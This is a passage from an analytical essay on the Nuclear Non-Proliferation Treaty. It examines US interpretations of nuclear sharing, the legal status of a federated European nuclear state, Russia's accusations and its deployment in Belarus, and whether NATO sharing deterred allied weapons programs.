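The rest of the note relied on the principle that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit. The treaty neither prohibits countries from merging nor requires a merging country to destroy its weapons, so it must permit a federated European state with its own nuclear weapons. West Germany would not violate Article II by joining, because only the new state would acquire the weapons.

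The argument works for a complete merger, since no separate Britain would be left to transfer anything. This is also why the Americans insisted on a single defence and foreign policy. If Britain survived as a state with its own armed forces, its government would have to decide to give up the warheads, and doing so would be a transfer.

But the argument depends on the new state inheriting Britain's legal status along with its bombs. The draft treaty attached to Malin's paper defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A federation founded later could meet that condition only by counting British or French tests as its own. The articles do not mention succession, and the claim that a federation could inherit the status rests on the American interpretation.

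### The years before federation

Knappstein accepted the argument but doubted that it would help. He said Europe would become a closer union over many years and in many stages, and he wanted to know what a European defence community could own in the meantime.

Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, told him that such a community could not receive warheads. It could own, manage and pay for aircraft and missiles, as long as the warheads stayed under arrangements like NATO's existing ones. Knappstein asked about nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down other missiles, but Foster saw no exception for defensive weapons. Bunn mentioned research on interceptors that used conventional explosives or lasers, which the treaty would not cover.

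The Italian representative at NATO objected to this on 1 February 1967, arguing that Europe could not achieve full federation if the existing nuclear powers kept control of the weapons throughout the intermediate stages. He had a point, because governments preparing to merge their armed forces would normally start by sharing some of them, but on the American reading they could share the warheads only after the merger was complete.

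Rusk had suggested to Knappstein that the treaty's review and withdrawal clauses could solve the problem. When Knappstein asked how, Foster said he did not know exactly what Rusk had in mind. Neither review nor withdrawal looked promising. A review conference could lead to an amendment, but under the draft of January 1967 an amendment needed the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, including the Soviet Union. A state that withdrew had to declare that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and a voluntary plan for closer union would fit that description poorly.

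### What the Soviet Union heard

Rusk told Knappstein on 11 January 1967 that the two superpowers could not differ on the meaning of any significant part of the treaty, because the Senate would examine it too closely. On 16 January Vorontsov, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy, asked Bunn what the Americans had told the Germans about the European option. Bunn explained that a federated Europe could succeed to the nuclear status of a member. According to the State Department history, Vorontsov "neither agreed nor disagreed" and said he did not know Moscow's position. Two days later Rusk made the same point to Dobrynin and added that Washington would need an agreed interpretation before it submitted the treaty to the Senate.

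George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, thought that his government had not raised the option with the Soviets, and warned that the Soviets could sign the treaty and dispute the point later. Foster assured Knappstein on 18 January that the Americans had discussed it with the Soviets, who had not complained, and added that the less anyone said about it, the better. His assurance was accurate but weak, because Vorontsov had given no answer and Rusk had spoken to Dobrynin only that day.

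In a diplomatic note of 3 February, Bonn asked the United States to put its interpretations in binding form, for instance through an exchange of notes, and to notify the Soviet Union of them officially. It also wanted a binding Soviet statement that Moscow had no right to veto European integration in foreign policy and defence. Some German leaders wanted a permanent assurance that a European union could inherit the weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The Archive adds that American officials supported the German interpretation but did not want to antagonise Moscow by stressing it.

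By late February Rusk was aiming for less than an agreed interpretation. He told colleagues that Washington would be in a strong position if the Soviets did not challenge its public interpretation. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, received the four answers on 28 April without comment, and Alberque finds that Soviet speakers did not mention them in the rest of the negotiations. The answers entered the congressional record in July 1968. Soviet officials had said they would delay ratification until they knew the outcome of the Senate's hearings, so Moscow had time to object before ratifying.

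The Soviet silence is weaker support for the American reading on succession than on consultation within NATO. Gromyko himself had said that the treaty should not ban consultation. On succession, the Soviets objected in June 1966, gave a non-committal reply in January 1967 and then said nothing. A later government in Moscow could still dispute the American reading, as McGhee feared.

### British caution during the bid for Europe

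Britain had one of the two arsenals that a European federation might inherit, but its ministers said little about the option in 1967. Prime Minister Wilson was preparing a second application to join the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, and did not want to offend West Germany. Baylis writes that Wilson deliberately let the superpowers lead the treaty negotiations.

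Craig's *The United Kingdom, an Integrating Europe, and the NPT Negotiations* quotes British records of 1 March 1967 in which the foreign secretary, George Brown, wanted the British position on the treaty to be "distinctively European". In the same records, Wilson said that Britain should speak as a European power and not be "seeking to fight American battles". Craig's documents deal mainly with a dispute over inspections, in which the Community's members wanted their own atomic agency, Euratom, to keep checking their civilian plants.

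The British also had less reason to object to the American interpretation of 1967, which no longer allowed the majority-vote force that had worried them two years earlier. Under it, Britain's weapons could pass to a federation only if Britain chose to join one. President de Gaulle rejected Britain's application to join the European Communities on 27 November 1967.

### Five designs for a European deterrent

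The same test applies to other ways of building a European deterrent. The French representative told NATO in February 1967 that his government would not sign the treaty, but France joined in the 1990s. Article I therefore now binds both European countries that could supply the weapons, Britain and France.

| Design | Custody of the warheads | Control | On the American reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French or British guarantee with consultation | France or Britain | France or Britain | Allowed |
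| French aircraft stationed in an allied state | France | France | Allowed |
| Jointly commanded European force that owns only aircraft and missiles | France or Britain | France or Britain | Allowed |
| Jointly commanded European force that owns warheads or can order their use | The force, if it owns them | The force | Banned |
| Federal European state | The new state | The new state | Allowed by succession |

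A guarantee with consultation is the easiest arrangement to reconcile with the treaty. France or Britain would promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons and would regularly discuss targets and plans with that ally. The ally could have a veto over weapons fired from its territory, but it could not make France or Britain fire.

French nuclear-armed aircraft based in an allied state would be easier to justify under the treaty than the American bombs in West Germany, provided that French crews flew the aircraft and French soldiers guarded the warheads. France would not have to hand over any weapons, even in wartime. The host could refuse to let the aircraft stay, but it could not send them on a mission. If the host's own pilots were to carry French bombs, France would need the American argument that the treaty no longer applies once war begins.

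A jointly commanded European force could have a common headquarters, aircraft and missiles, paid for by all its members, but its French and British warheads would have to remain under French and British control. The members could require unanimity before firing, since each nuclear state would still decide about its own warheads, but they could not let a majority overrule the state that supplied the warheads. Britain and France could not avoid the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons by pooling their warheads in a body that only the two of them owned, because the ban covers transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", including nuclear states.

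Even the kind of joint force that the treaty permitted was politically risky. Fisher told the White House in September 1966 that he believed the Soviet Union would withdraw from the treaty if the allies created one. The allies would also have been paying for weapons that another government could refuse to use, which was the problem Kennedy saw in the Multilateral Force.

A federal European state would give Germans and Italians a share in the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and neither London nor Paris could take that share back. The Americans thought the treaty allowed this, but only if Britain or France first gave up its separate armed forces and foreign policy. Alberque wrote in 2017 that the questions about a nuclear-armed European state seemed "far-fetched from today's perspective".

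## The dispute over whether the treaty permits nuclear sharing

In April 1967 the United States answered four questions in writing, the last of which was the one about a federal Europe. The other three concerned what NATO was already doing, and nuclear sharing still depends on the answers to them. Some governments have never accepted those answers. The Soviet Union received them before the draft treaty was public, but Russia has since accused NATO of breaking the treaty.

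### The first three answers

Ambassador Knappstein brought West Germany's questions to Foster and his colleagues in January 1967. He said that Article I, read superficially, seemed to forbid "all options of any kind". The ban on transfers to any recipient already covered alliances, so he worried about the added word "indirectly", which he suspected the Soviets could use against the talks in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group.

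According to the State Department's record, Foster called the treaty's term "indirectly" "a word of art" that gave the Soviets some psychological reassurance. Bunn recalled an example from Geneva in which a nuclear state leaves a weapon in an unguarded house, an ally eventually takes it, and both claim that nobody transferred anything. Meeker said the word ruled out transfers through a go-between but did not widen the meaning of "transfer". He also confirmed that allies could draw up contingency plans, choose targets in advance and discuss strategy.

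The first three of the written answers that followed in April were, in substance:

1. The treaty deals only with what it prohibits. It bars the transfer of bombs and warheads, but not of the aircraft and missiles that carry them.
2. The treaty does not deal with consultation and planning among allies "so long as no transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them results".
3. The treaty does not deal with American weapons deployed on allied territory, because this involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

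Knappstein had asked in January where the line between peace and war would fall. He pointed out that the United States was fighting in Vietnam without a formal state of war, and asked what would happen during a NATO alert. Foster said that crews could attach warheads to aircraft and missiles in a crisis, since the safety devices would still prevent their use. The written answer referred to a decision to go to war, which also covered an undeclared war, but it did not specify whose decision would count.

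### What Moscow's silence meant

In Alberque's account, the Soviet side received the answers on 28 April 1967 and said nothing about them, then or later in the negotiations. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) goes further, claiming that the negotiating record "clearly shows" Soviet agreement to NATO's arrangements. Selezneva disagrees, writing that Moscow "firmly responded that it would not be bound by any one-sided interpretations". The Americans assured Moscow that it would not be bound, and accepted full responsibility for what they had told their allies.

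Alberque works largely from American documents. Selezneva's source is Roland Timerbaev, one of the six diplomats who drafted Articles I and II. In the introduction to *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), Timerbaev says he used official papers, open archives, and his own and other participants' memories. He published the book thirty years after the events and may have remembered the Soviet reservation as firmer than it was. But in 1999 Russia had not yet accused the United States of violating the treaty, so he had no accusation to defend.

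The best support for his version is a letter that Nicholas Katzenbach, the American under secretary of state, wrote to Defense Secretary Clark Clifford on 10 April 1968. Anna Hood, an international lawyer at the University of Auckland, quotes it in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026). Katzenbach explained that Articles I and II did not explicitly approve NATO's arrangements because the Soviet Union was not prepared to endorse them. The Americans had warned Moscow that it would create "a very serious problem" if it officially opposed the American interpretations. Katzenbach did not expect the Soviets to contradict these interpretations in public, but he accepted that they "could not be expected to be bound" by them.

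Another American document supports the same conclusion. *Questions Most Likely to be Asked*, the brief that officials received in March 1967, includes the question of how Washington could be sure that the Soviets would not interpret the treaty differently. The suggested reply begins, "We can never be sure".

Alberque's and Timerbaev's accounts are therefore compatible. The Soviet delegate could have said nothing on 28 April, and his government could have reserved its position afterwards. The two governments had an understanding that Moscow would not challenge NATO's arrangements openly, but they did not agree on what the treaty meant.

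This matters legally because a state can lose the right to object if it stays silent when others would expect a protest. Lawyers call this acquiescence. Hood thinks it is unclear whether the Soviet Union acquiesced. If Timerbaev is right, the Soviet Union refused to be bound and so did not acquiesce.

The Soviet position also varied from one answer to another. Timerbaev himself writes that the Soviet foreign ministry did not regard NATO's nuclear consultations as an obstacle when it prepared Gromyko's instructions for the September 1966 talks. No comparable Soviet source supports the claim about war. In early 1967 the Soviet embassy in Bonn was even stricter, arguing that a West German veto over weapons fired from German soil would require a joint control organization, which the treaty would forbid. Knappstein, who reported this, admitted that the embassy was not an entirely authoritative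 source. Meeker thought it absurd to equate a veto with a transfer because he considered them opposites.

### The meaning of "transfer" and "control"

About 190 states belong to the treaty, and a private understanding between two of them cannot settle its meaning for the rest. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a lawyer starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers what the parties have later agreed or consistently done. If the meaning is still unclear, the drafting record can help.

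Hood applies these rules to four practices: stationing weapons in an allied country, training allied personnel to use them, planning together, and handing the weapons over in war. She concludes that the treaty forbids the wartime handover, but that nobody can establish whether it forbids the other three. She had expected a different result, because she had always read the two articles as a ban on nuclear sharing.

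Dictionaries define "transfer" both as moving something from one person or place to another and as handing over possession or control of it. The United States transferred a bomb in the first sense when it flew one to a West German base, but not in the second, because American soldiers still guarded it. The treaty's purpose of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons does not settle which definition applies, because the two sides disagree about whether a weapon has spread when it moves to another country or only when that country gets control of it.

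Opponents of sharing can point out that Article I bans the transfer of weapons "or control over" them. They might argue that the second phrase would be redundant if a transfer of weapons always involved control. Hood rejects this argument because a state can also transfer control of a weapon without moving it. For example, the United States could give an ally the codes to launch a missile based on American soil. The phrase "directly, or indirectly" does not settle the dispute either, because it broadens the ways in which a state might make a forbidden transfer but does not define a transfer.

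"Control" is ambiguous too. It can mean power over something or a "restraining or directing influence" on it. Members of the Nuclear Planning Group have some influence on when NATO would use American weapons, but they cannot order the weapons' use or stop the president from using them elsewhere. Hood considers both readings possible. The American reading is easier to defend to someone who knows that Soviet negotiators had dropped their proposed ban on participating in control, as Bunn reminded Knappstein. But most of the states that signed took no part in that bargain.

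### What the other negotiators knew

Under the rules Hood applies, material from the negotiations counts only if it reveals an understanding that all the negotiating states shared. The members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee had no such understanding at the start. The Soviet Union objected to shared ownership and control but would have allowed a nuclear state to station its own weapons abroad. Many non-aligned countries and some Soviet allies wanted to forbid that. India saw no reason why members of alliances should receive "a special dispensation". The Latin American states proposed banning the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment" of nuclear weapons, and Poland wanted to ban moving them to another country even if their owner kept control.

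Hood finds that these differences persisted in how governments understood the final text. The scholar Mika Hayashi concluded in 2021 that the treaty permits nuclear sharing. Hood objects that Hayashi relied on secondary accounts of the American-Soviet talks and considered governments' practice only from 1995 onwards.

A better reply to Hood uses the public record she assembled. In July 1966 the Mexican delegate observed that neither the American nor the Soviet draft appeared to forbid stationing nuclear weapons abroad, as long as the nuclear power kept control of them. When India saw the agreed text in 1967, it complained that the drafters had not tried to address stationing or the training of foreign soldiers. Mauritius complained in 1968 that the treaty did not prohibit storing or transporting nuclear weapons on the parties' territory. India and Mauritius both regarded the gap as a weakness,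 so they would have had good reason to say that the treaty banned these practices if they had believed it did.

The main statement against the American reading comes from Czechoslovakia, which praised the articles in August 1967 for leaving "no loop-holes". Its delegate did not mention stationing, and he was supporting a text that his country's Soviet ally had just co-sponsored. The evidence on stationing and training therefore favours the American reading more than Hood allows. There is less evidence on joint planning. Hood thinks the non-NATO states would have protested if they had not assumed that the treaty excluded it, but he is inferring their view from their silence.

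The United States told its allies much more than it told the rest of the committee. According to the State Department's official history, a Belgian representative at NATO asked in September 1967 for an interpretation of Article III, on inspections, like those the allies already had for the first two articles. Allies outside NATO also knew of the American interpretations. *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1968) records that the Australian embassy had sent them home by 16 March 1968. A month later, according to *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* (1968), Canadian officials gave an Australian diplomat the first interpretation as the starting point for their own legal advice.

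Hood and her research assistant found no reference to the interpretations in the committee's records. The omission was at least partly deliberate. Katzenbach wrote in April 1968 that a public discussion before the treaty reached the Senate would not serve American or allied interests. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and the interpretations became public in the Senate eight days later, after 56 states had signed. In 1999 a Swedish diplomat said that Sweden had signed without knowing about them. He added that letting non-nuclear states use nuclear weapons in war contradicted Sweden's reasons for signing.

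Hood's evidence on the secrecy is convincing, but the secrecy had less effect than the dates suggest. The treaty did not enter into force until March 1970, so most of the early signatories could study the American interpretations before they ratified it, as could states that joined later. But a state could know about another government's interpretation without accepting it, and the American answers remain evidence of what the United States and its allies believed.

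### The claim that the treaty stops applying in war

The wartime exception is the weakest part of the American case. The treaty mentions war only in its preamble, as a danger to be averted. Its withdrawal clause, Article X, requires a state that wants to leave to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and an explanation. Hood argues that a state would hardly need this procedure if the treaty lapsed automatically in an emergency. She also cites the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which concluded in 2011 that an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. The commission's articles are not binding, but they are influential.

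NATO wanted an exception because three months' notice of withdrawal would be useless in a nuclear crisis, but that does not show that the other parties granted one. A war between NATO and Russia might also start without nuclear weapons, and the many states outside it would still want the treaty to hold. Both points count against the argument that a treaty meant to help prevent nuclear war loses its purpose once such a war begins.

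In January 1967 Meeker suggested a different argument to Knappstein, that the treaty dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons, not with decisions to use them. The Soviets had included the word "use" in their earlier draft, and the Americans had refused to accept it. Meeker's argument avoids the awkward claim that the treaty stops applying. It works well for an American crew flying from a German base, but less well for the two-key arrangement, which depends on handing the bomb to an ally first.

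Hood finds further support in the declaration that the treaty's parties adopted by consensus in 1985. It calls for preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances", which she reads as an agreement that the articles apply in war. This reading is doubtful, because the phrase describes a shared goal and NATO's members kept their wartime plans after accepting it. Hood also says that the drafting record supports her on this point, although she finds that the Geneva committee never discussed wartime transfers after it received the agreed text. Her argument from the treaty's wording is strong enough without either claim.

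Hood treats training and the wartime handover as separate questions, but if she is right that the handover would be illegal, training becomes harder to defend as well. Article I also forbids the nuclear states to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire control over nuclear weapons. An allied pilot who practises for a nuclear mission is preparing to take over an American bomb. If giving him the bomb would be illegal, the United States is arguably already assisting an illegal acquisition. The United States would have to answer that nobody acquires anything during an exercise, and that the president might never order the handover.

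### Ten review conferences

The parties review the treaty every five years or so. A consensus at one of these conferences could clarify what the articles mean, and so could practice that is "concordant, common and consistent". Hood's survey of the records shows how little the parties have agreed:

| Conference | Agreed text on Articles I and II | Objections and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | All parties had "faithfully observed" their obligations | Yugoslavia recorded "profound divergencies" on fundamental issues |
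| 1980 | None | Morocco found it difficult not to consider deployment in other states contrary to Article I |
| 1985 | Acknowledged the parties' own declarations of compliance | Sri Lanka called the stationing of weapons with allies a breach; Peru and Yugoslavia also criticised it |
| 1990 | None | North Korea wanted a ban on deployment abroad |
| 1995 | None | Egypt and Tanzania found Article I unclear; Mexico asked for clarification |
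| 2000 | Reaffirmed the commitments | The UN has not published the debates |
| 2005 | None | China and the Non-Aligned Movement called for an end to nuclear sharing |
| 2010 | Reaffirmed the commitments | Iran said that Article I required nuclear states to refrain from sharing |
| 2015 | None | Iran and Russia alleged violations |
| 2022 | None | Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement alleged violations; China called sharing proliferation |

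The 1975 statement is the most useful for NATO because the United States and the Soviet Union were both openly stationing nuclear weapons in other countries at the time. Yugoslavia did not block the consensus but said it would have voted against the document. Not every later speaker objected to stationing. Venezuela said in 1990 that the articles did not explicitly prohibit it as long as the nuclear state kept control.

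Only a few governments raised the subject at most of these conferences, and it took up little time. This suggests that many parties tolerated nuclear sharing, especially during the Cold War. But Hood is right that this record does not amount to agreement, because the objections began early and kept returning, and since 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement has made them on behalf of a large group of states.

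### Russia's accusation and the weapons in Belarus

According to Selezneva, the Soviet Union continued to believe that NATO's arrangements violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but it had reason to say little because it kept large nuclear forces on its own allies' territory. The Soviet statement at the 1985 review conference even implied that stationing was lawful. After the Cold War, Moscow brought its weapons home and began demanding that the United States do the same.

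For years Russia avoided calling NATO's practice illegal. Selezneva dates the formal accusation to 2014 and connects it to the American charge that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. At the 2015 review conference, the Russian representative, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that NATO trained soldiers from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and included those states in nuclear planning. Russia called this "a blatant violation" of Articles I and II. It repeated the accusation at the review conference of August 2022.

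By then Belarus was preparing to host Russian weapons. In February 2022 it held a vote on a new constitution that removed the country's ban on nuclear weapons. President Vladimir Putin announced the deployment on 25 March 2023, and Russian personnel began training Belarusians the following month. In June Putin said the first warheads had arrived, and in December President Alexander Lukashenko said the deliveries were complete. Hood's account of the deployment relies on the two presidents' statements.

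Putin defended the plan by pointing to the United States, which had long stationed weapons with its allies and trained their pilots. He said Russia would do the same "without violating our obligations". That claim is hard to reconcile with what his diplomats had told the other parties to the treaty seven months earlier. Either training allied crews violates the treaty and Russia violated it in Belarus, or it does not and Russia's main complaint against NATO fails. The training also broke with Soviet practice. Selezneva writes that Moscow had never allowed its Cold War allies any access to nuclear weapons.

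American nuclear bombs have remained in Europe despite political as well as legal doubts. In 2009 Germany proposed withdrawing them, and in February 2010 it joined Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway in asking NATO to discuss the idea. American officials were willing to remove the bombs if the allies wanted this. Some former members of the Warsaw Pact wanted them to stay as a sign of American commitment, and NATO kept them.

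Hood lists Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the current host countries, based on a map from March 2023. The weapons are B61 bombs in American custody, and allied crews practise with them in an annual exercise called Steadfast Noon. Every NATO member except France now belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group.

Selezneva summarises NATO's three reasons for considering the arrangement lawful: it existed before the treaty, all signatories accepted it when they concluded the treaty, and later arms control agreements did not change it. The second claim is too strong, because Katzenbach's letter shows that the Soviet Union had not endorsed the arrangement, and Sweden apparently did not know how the Americans interpreted the treaty.

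The eleventh review conference was due to open in New York in April 2026, two months after the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, published Hood's article. Review conferences adopt final documents by consensus, so the United States and Russia can each block any text that condemns its own deployments.

Hood therefore advises opponents of nuclear sharing to rely instead on Article VI, which obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that they must also conclude those negotiations. Hood argues that if NATO members had made steady progress towards disarmament, they would have begun to give up nuclear sharing long ago, and that Russia moved in the wrong direction when it armed Belarus.

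An argument based on Article VI avoids the dispute over "transfer" and "control", but the article applies to all nuclear weapons, wherever they are. The United States could end the sharing by bringing every B61 home from Europe without reducing its arsenal. NATO can also point to its 1999 strategic concept, which referred to radically reducing the alliance's reliance on nuclear forces. The argument is stronger against the arrangement with Belarus, because Russia created it where none had existed since the Cold War.

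The objection would be equally strong against new arrangements in Asia. Hood notes that Japan and South Korea have shown strong interest in nuclear sharing with the United States. Neither could argue, as NATO does, that its arrangement is older than the treaty.

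## Did nuclear sharing replace allied weapons programs?

The comparison with frontier AI depends on whether nuclear sharing kept allies from building their own weapons, and the allies' behaviour offers a partial test. Sharing might have given an ally enough protection or standing that it no longer wanted a bomb. It might also have made the ally want its own weapons more, because pilots who train with nuclear weapons and ministers who discuss targets may come to want a force that nobody else can veto. Or it might have made no difference, because the ally's choice depended on a promise of defence, American troops or American threats.

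If sharing satisfied allies, they should have dropped their own efforts after Washington made an offer, and because of it. Four allies had taken steps towards a weapon before they received one:

| | First steps | American offers | What the ally did |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Joint project with France and Italy, by 1957 | Two-key weapons, December 1957; joint fleet, December 1960 | No new weapons project after June 1958 |
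| Italy | The same joint project | The same two offers | No new weapons project after June 1958 |
| Britain | Decision to build, 1947; first test, 1952 | Thor missiles on two-key terms, after Sputnik; Polaris missiles, December 1962 | Kept its own warheads |
| France | Government working groups, late 1954 | Two-key weapons, December 1957; Polaris missiles, after Nassau | First test, February 1960; refused Polaris, January 1963 |

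### West Germany and Italy

*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of American alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons, traces West German interest in the bomb to a fear that American troops would leave. On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report was unsubstantiated, but Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". In October he moved Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the ministry of defence. In February 1957 he said publicly that France and West Germany might produce nuclear weapons together on French territory, which the wording of his 1954 promise allowed.

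Italy joined France and West Germany in a secret nuclear weapons project. Lanoszka dates its start to 1956 in some places and 1957 in others, but either date is before NATO offered two-key weapons in December 1957. The project continued after the offer until de Gaulle ended it in June 1958, just after he returned to power, because he thought France should arm itself and not its allies.

American pressure did not end the project either. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that Eisenhower did not object to West German nuclear weapons. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma* describes him as a supporter of the joint project. Lanoszka writes that American officials knew of a joint venture but were unsure how far it involved nuclear weapons. If so, Eisenhower may have backed European cooperation without knowing exactly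 what it included.

West Germany did not try again. Lanoszka thinks de Gaulle had left it with poor options, since another European partnership was unlikely and a program at home risked detection and censure. But American two-key weapons were arriving at about the same time, so the timing also fits the explanation that nuclear sharing replaced a German program.

Italy's case is less clear. Its government accepted American warheads almost without discussion and showed early interest in the joint fleet, though domestic politics later reduced that interest. This behavior fits both a satisfied ally and a country that had never wanted a bomb enough to build one alone. Because France closed the joint weapons project, nobody can say whether the American warheads would have persuaded Italy to leave it.

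West German restraint also had limits, and American bombs on the country's airfields did not remove its option to build its own. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years West Germany's power reactors would produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By 1976 the country had seven reactors in operation and twelve more under construction, and it could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It had commercial reasons for all of this, but Lanoszka counts it as hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a weapon without deciding to build one.

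### Britain and France

Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed, when the United States had not yet committed itself to defending Western Europe. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, a draft paper of 2014, nevertheless attributes both the British and the French programs to doubts about that commitment. Lanoszka finds that later doubts strengthened the British wish for a bomb but that the original motives were older. Britain had faced German bombers alone in 1940, and its leaders believed that a great power had to master atomic technology. They would have preferred to develop the weapon with the United States, but Congress had forbidden American officials to share the secrets.

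American help later kept the British force going. Britain took sixty Thor missiles on two-key terms and went on making warheads for its own bombers. Those bombers were becoming vulnerable to Soviet air defences, and neither missile that Britain developed itself proved satisfactory. Britain therefore relied on Skybolt and, after the Americans cancelled that, on Polaris. By the early 1970s the force consisted of four British-built submarines, each carrying sixteen American missiles with British warheads.

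Because the British program relied on American missiles, Washington had a chance to end it. When Britain was counting on Skybolt, some members of its defence establishment quietly suggested handing control of the weapons to the Americans in return for the best available terms. Before Harold Wilson's visit in December 1964, George Ball urged Johnson to persuade him that Britain could not afford its missile submarines. Rusk also thought Britain would do better to cancel Polaris and keep the savings. Johnson decided against trying, in part because he wanted Britain to keep its military commitments around the world as the Vietnam War grew more expensive.

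France had working groups on weapons production by the end of 1954 and set up a test centre in Algeria in 1957. French military leaders had already concluded that only countries with their own arsenals would keep "some degree of autonomy in defense". They had seen the United States decline to use nuclear weapons for them in Indochina and then oppose France and Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Paris free. Nuclear sharing could not remove this doubt, because France would still need the American president's consent to use a two-key bomb.

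Lanoszka attributes the French nuclear force's independence to France's strong economy, which grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973. France did not need American missiles or money, so Washington had little to withhold. Wealth made it possible to refuse American help, but the refusal also depended on de Gaulle's ambitions for France. He turned down Polaris even though it would have saved France years of work.

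### American threats and West German restraint

West Germany depended on American protection much more than France did. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that guarantees alone may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, summarises the theory as saying that an insecure ally always has reason to want a weapon because it can never be certain of its protector's future intentions. In this theory, the threat works if the ally depends heavily on its protector and can expect continued protection in return for giving up the weapon.

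Lanoszka asks how threatening to abandon an ally could stop it from seeking nuclear weapons if fear of abandonment was why it wanted them. In the theory, the threat is conditional. An ally that complies keeps its protector, while one that builds a bomb may lose that protection during the dangerous years before the bomb is ready. This is coherent, but the ally must believe both the threat and the promise of protection.

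There is some evidence of threats. On 21 November 1961 Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he still stood by his 1954 promise. Adenauer said he did, but that it was legally valid only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". Kennedy told the British that if West Germany broke the promise, the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. This shows how seriously Kennedy took the matter, but the threat could have restrained West Germany only if its government had learned of it.

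Gerzhoy's case relies more on a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kiesinger. According to the American record, Rostow said that if West Germany refused the treaty and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and "might well be destroyed" in the period that followed.

Lanoszka gives several reasons to doubt that this conversation was decisive. West German leaders had already decided against a bomb of their own. Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger about the meeting did not mention the threat. The Johnson administration had chosen a policy of "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". Kiesinger also never signed the treaty. West Germany signed in November 1969 under Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with Eastern Europe. The Nixon administration was applying little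 pressure at the time.

Barzel could have passed the warning on in person, so its absence from his memorandum is weak evidence. The other points are stronger. But Lanoszka also quotes a 1968 memorandum by Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr, who thought that West Germany could not risk straining relations with "our protector, the United States". Kiesinger said privately in 1969 that West Germany would have to sign in the end, because it could do nothing against a superpower. Bonn clearly feared isolation, and the two scholars are closer on this than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about whether that fear could sway Bonn without threats from American officials.

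A dispute over money suggests that explicit threats had limited force. Washington wanted West Germany to buy enough American weapons to offset the cost of the American troops stationed there, and McNamara made it clear that keeping the troops there depended on the purchases. In the first year of an agreement signed in 1964, Bonn paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion it had promised. This does not refute Gerzhoy, because arms purchases mattered less than nuclear weapons. But the West Germans evidently doubted that the United States would leave while it needed them against the Soviet Union.

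### Guarantees and the statistical studies

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that only two kinds of state decide they need the bomb: very powerful ones, and weak ones without an ironclad security guarantee. Miller objects that West Germany was still interested in the bomb even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever given, with hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil. This is a fair objection to a theory about what allies want, but a weaker one to a theory about which states build a bomb, since West Germany never did.

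Several possible causes coincided in the four countries, so scholars have turned to larger samples to separate them. The simplest counts do not make security guarantees look effective. By Gerzhoy's count, as Miller reports it, 12 of 27 states under American protection, or 44 percent, explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka finds that five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered doing so by the 1970s, compared with one of seven in the Warsaw Pact. The comparison between the alliances is weak evidence because the numbers are so small that two more Warsaw Pact countries with a passing interest would have reversed it. The difference may also reflect Moscow's ability to coerce its allies in ways that Washington could not.

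Such counts also say nothing about how many of these countries would have sought weapons without a protector. Statistical studies try to answer this by comparing states with and without security commitments. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, find that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek the bomb. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, separates three kinds of commitment and gets a more mixed result:

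- strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on an ally's soil reduce its motive to build its own
- very limited evidence that alliances do so
- no evidence that foreign troops do so

A study can provide strong evidence that deployed weapons lower the odds of a weapons program even if the effect is small.

Reiter's result is the best statistical support for the idea that sharing satisfies allies, but it covers both two-key weapons and bombs based in allied countries that only American crews would deliver. It therefore does not show whether allies were reassured by their own part in delivering the bomb or just by its presence.

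The finding on troops conflicts with Lanoszka, who argues that allies judge an American guarantee mainly by the conventional forces behind it. West German history suggests one way to reconcile the two. American troops were in the country throughout, but Adenauer's interest in a bomb grew when he thought they might leave. A comparison between countries with and without foreign troops could easily miss the effect of an expected withdrawal.

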